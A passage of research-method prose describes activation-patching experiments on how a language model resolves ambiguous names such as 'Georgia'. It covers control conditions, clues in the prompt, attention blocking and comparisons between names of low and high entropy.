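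Copying an activation into another prompt can also disturb the model in ways unrelated to identity. As a control, researchers could copy an activation from a different sentence about the same entity. For example, if they replace the activation at "Georgia" in one sentence about the country with the activation at "Georgia" in another, the model's answer should stay the same.

A neutral prompt shows whether the model can use the activation when it has no other clue. To test whether the model relies on it in ordinary reading, researchers need a prompt that contains a clue, such as "In the American South, the capital of Georgia is". They would replace the activation at "Georgia" with one for the country. If the answer changes to "Tbilisi", the activation at the name has outweighed the rest of the sentence. If it stays "Atlanta", the model may be taking the information directly from "American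 South". Blocking attention from the last word to that phrase would help test this, although the information could still arrive through the other words.

The same procedure could test whether ambiguity makes a referent's identity harder for the model to use. Researchers would repeat it for names with low and high entropy, matching the bearers on how often the training text mentions them under the shared name. For each pair of bearers, they would record how often the model's answer matches the bearer whose activation was copied. Every test would involve only two bearers, so a lower rate for high-entropy names could not come from having more candidates.
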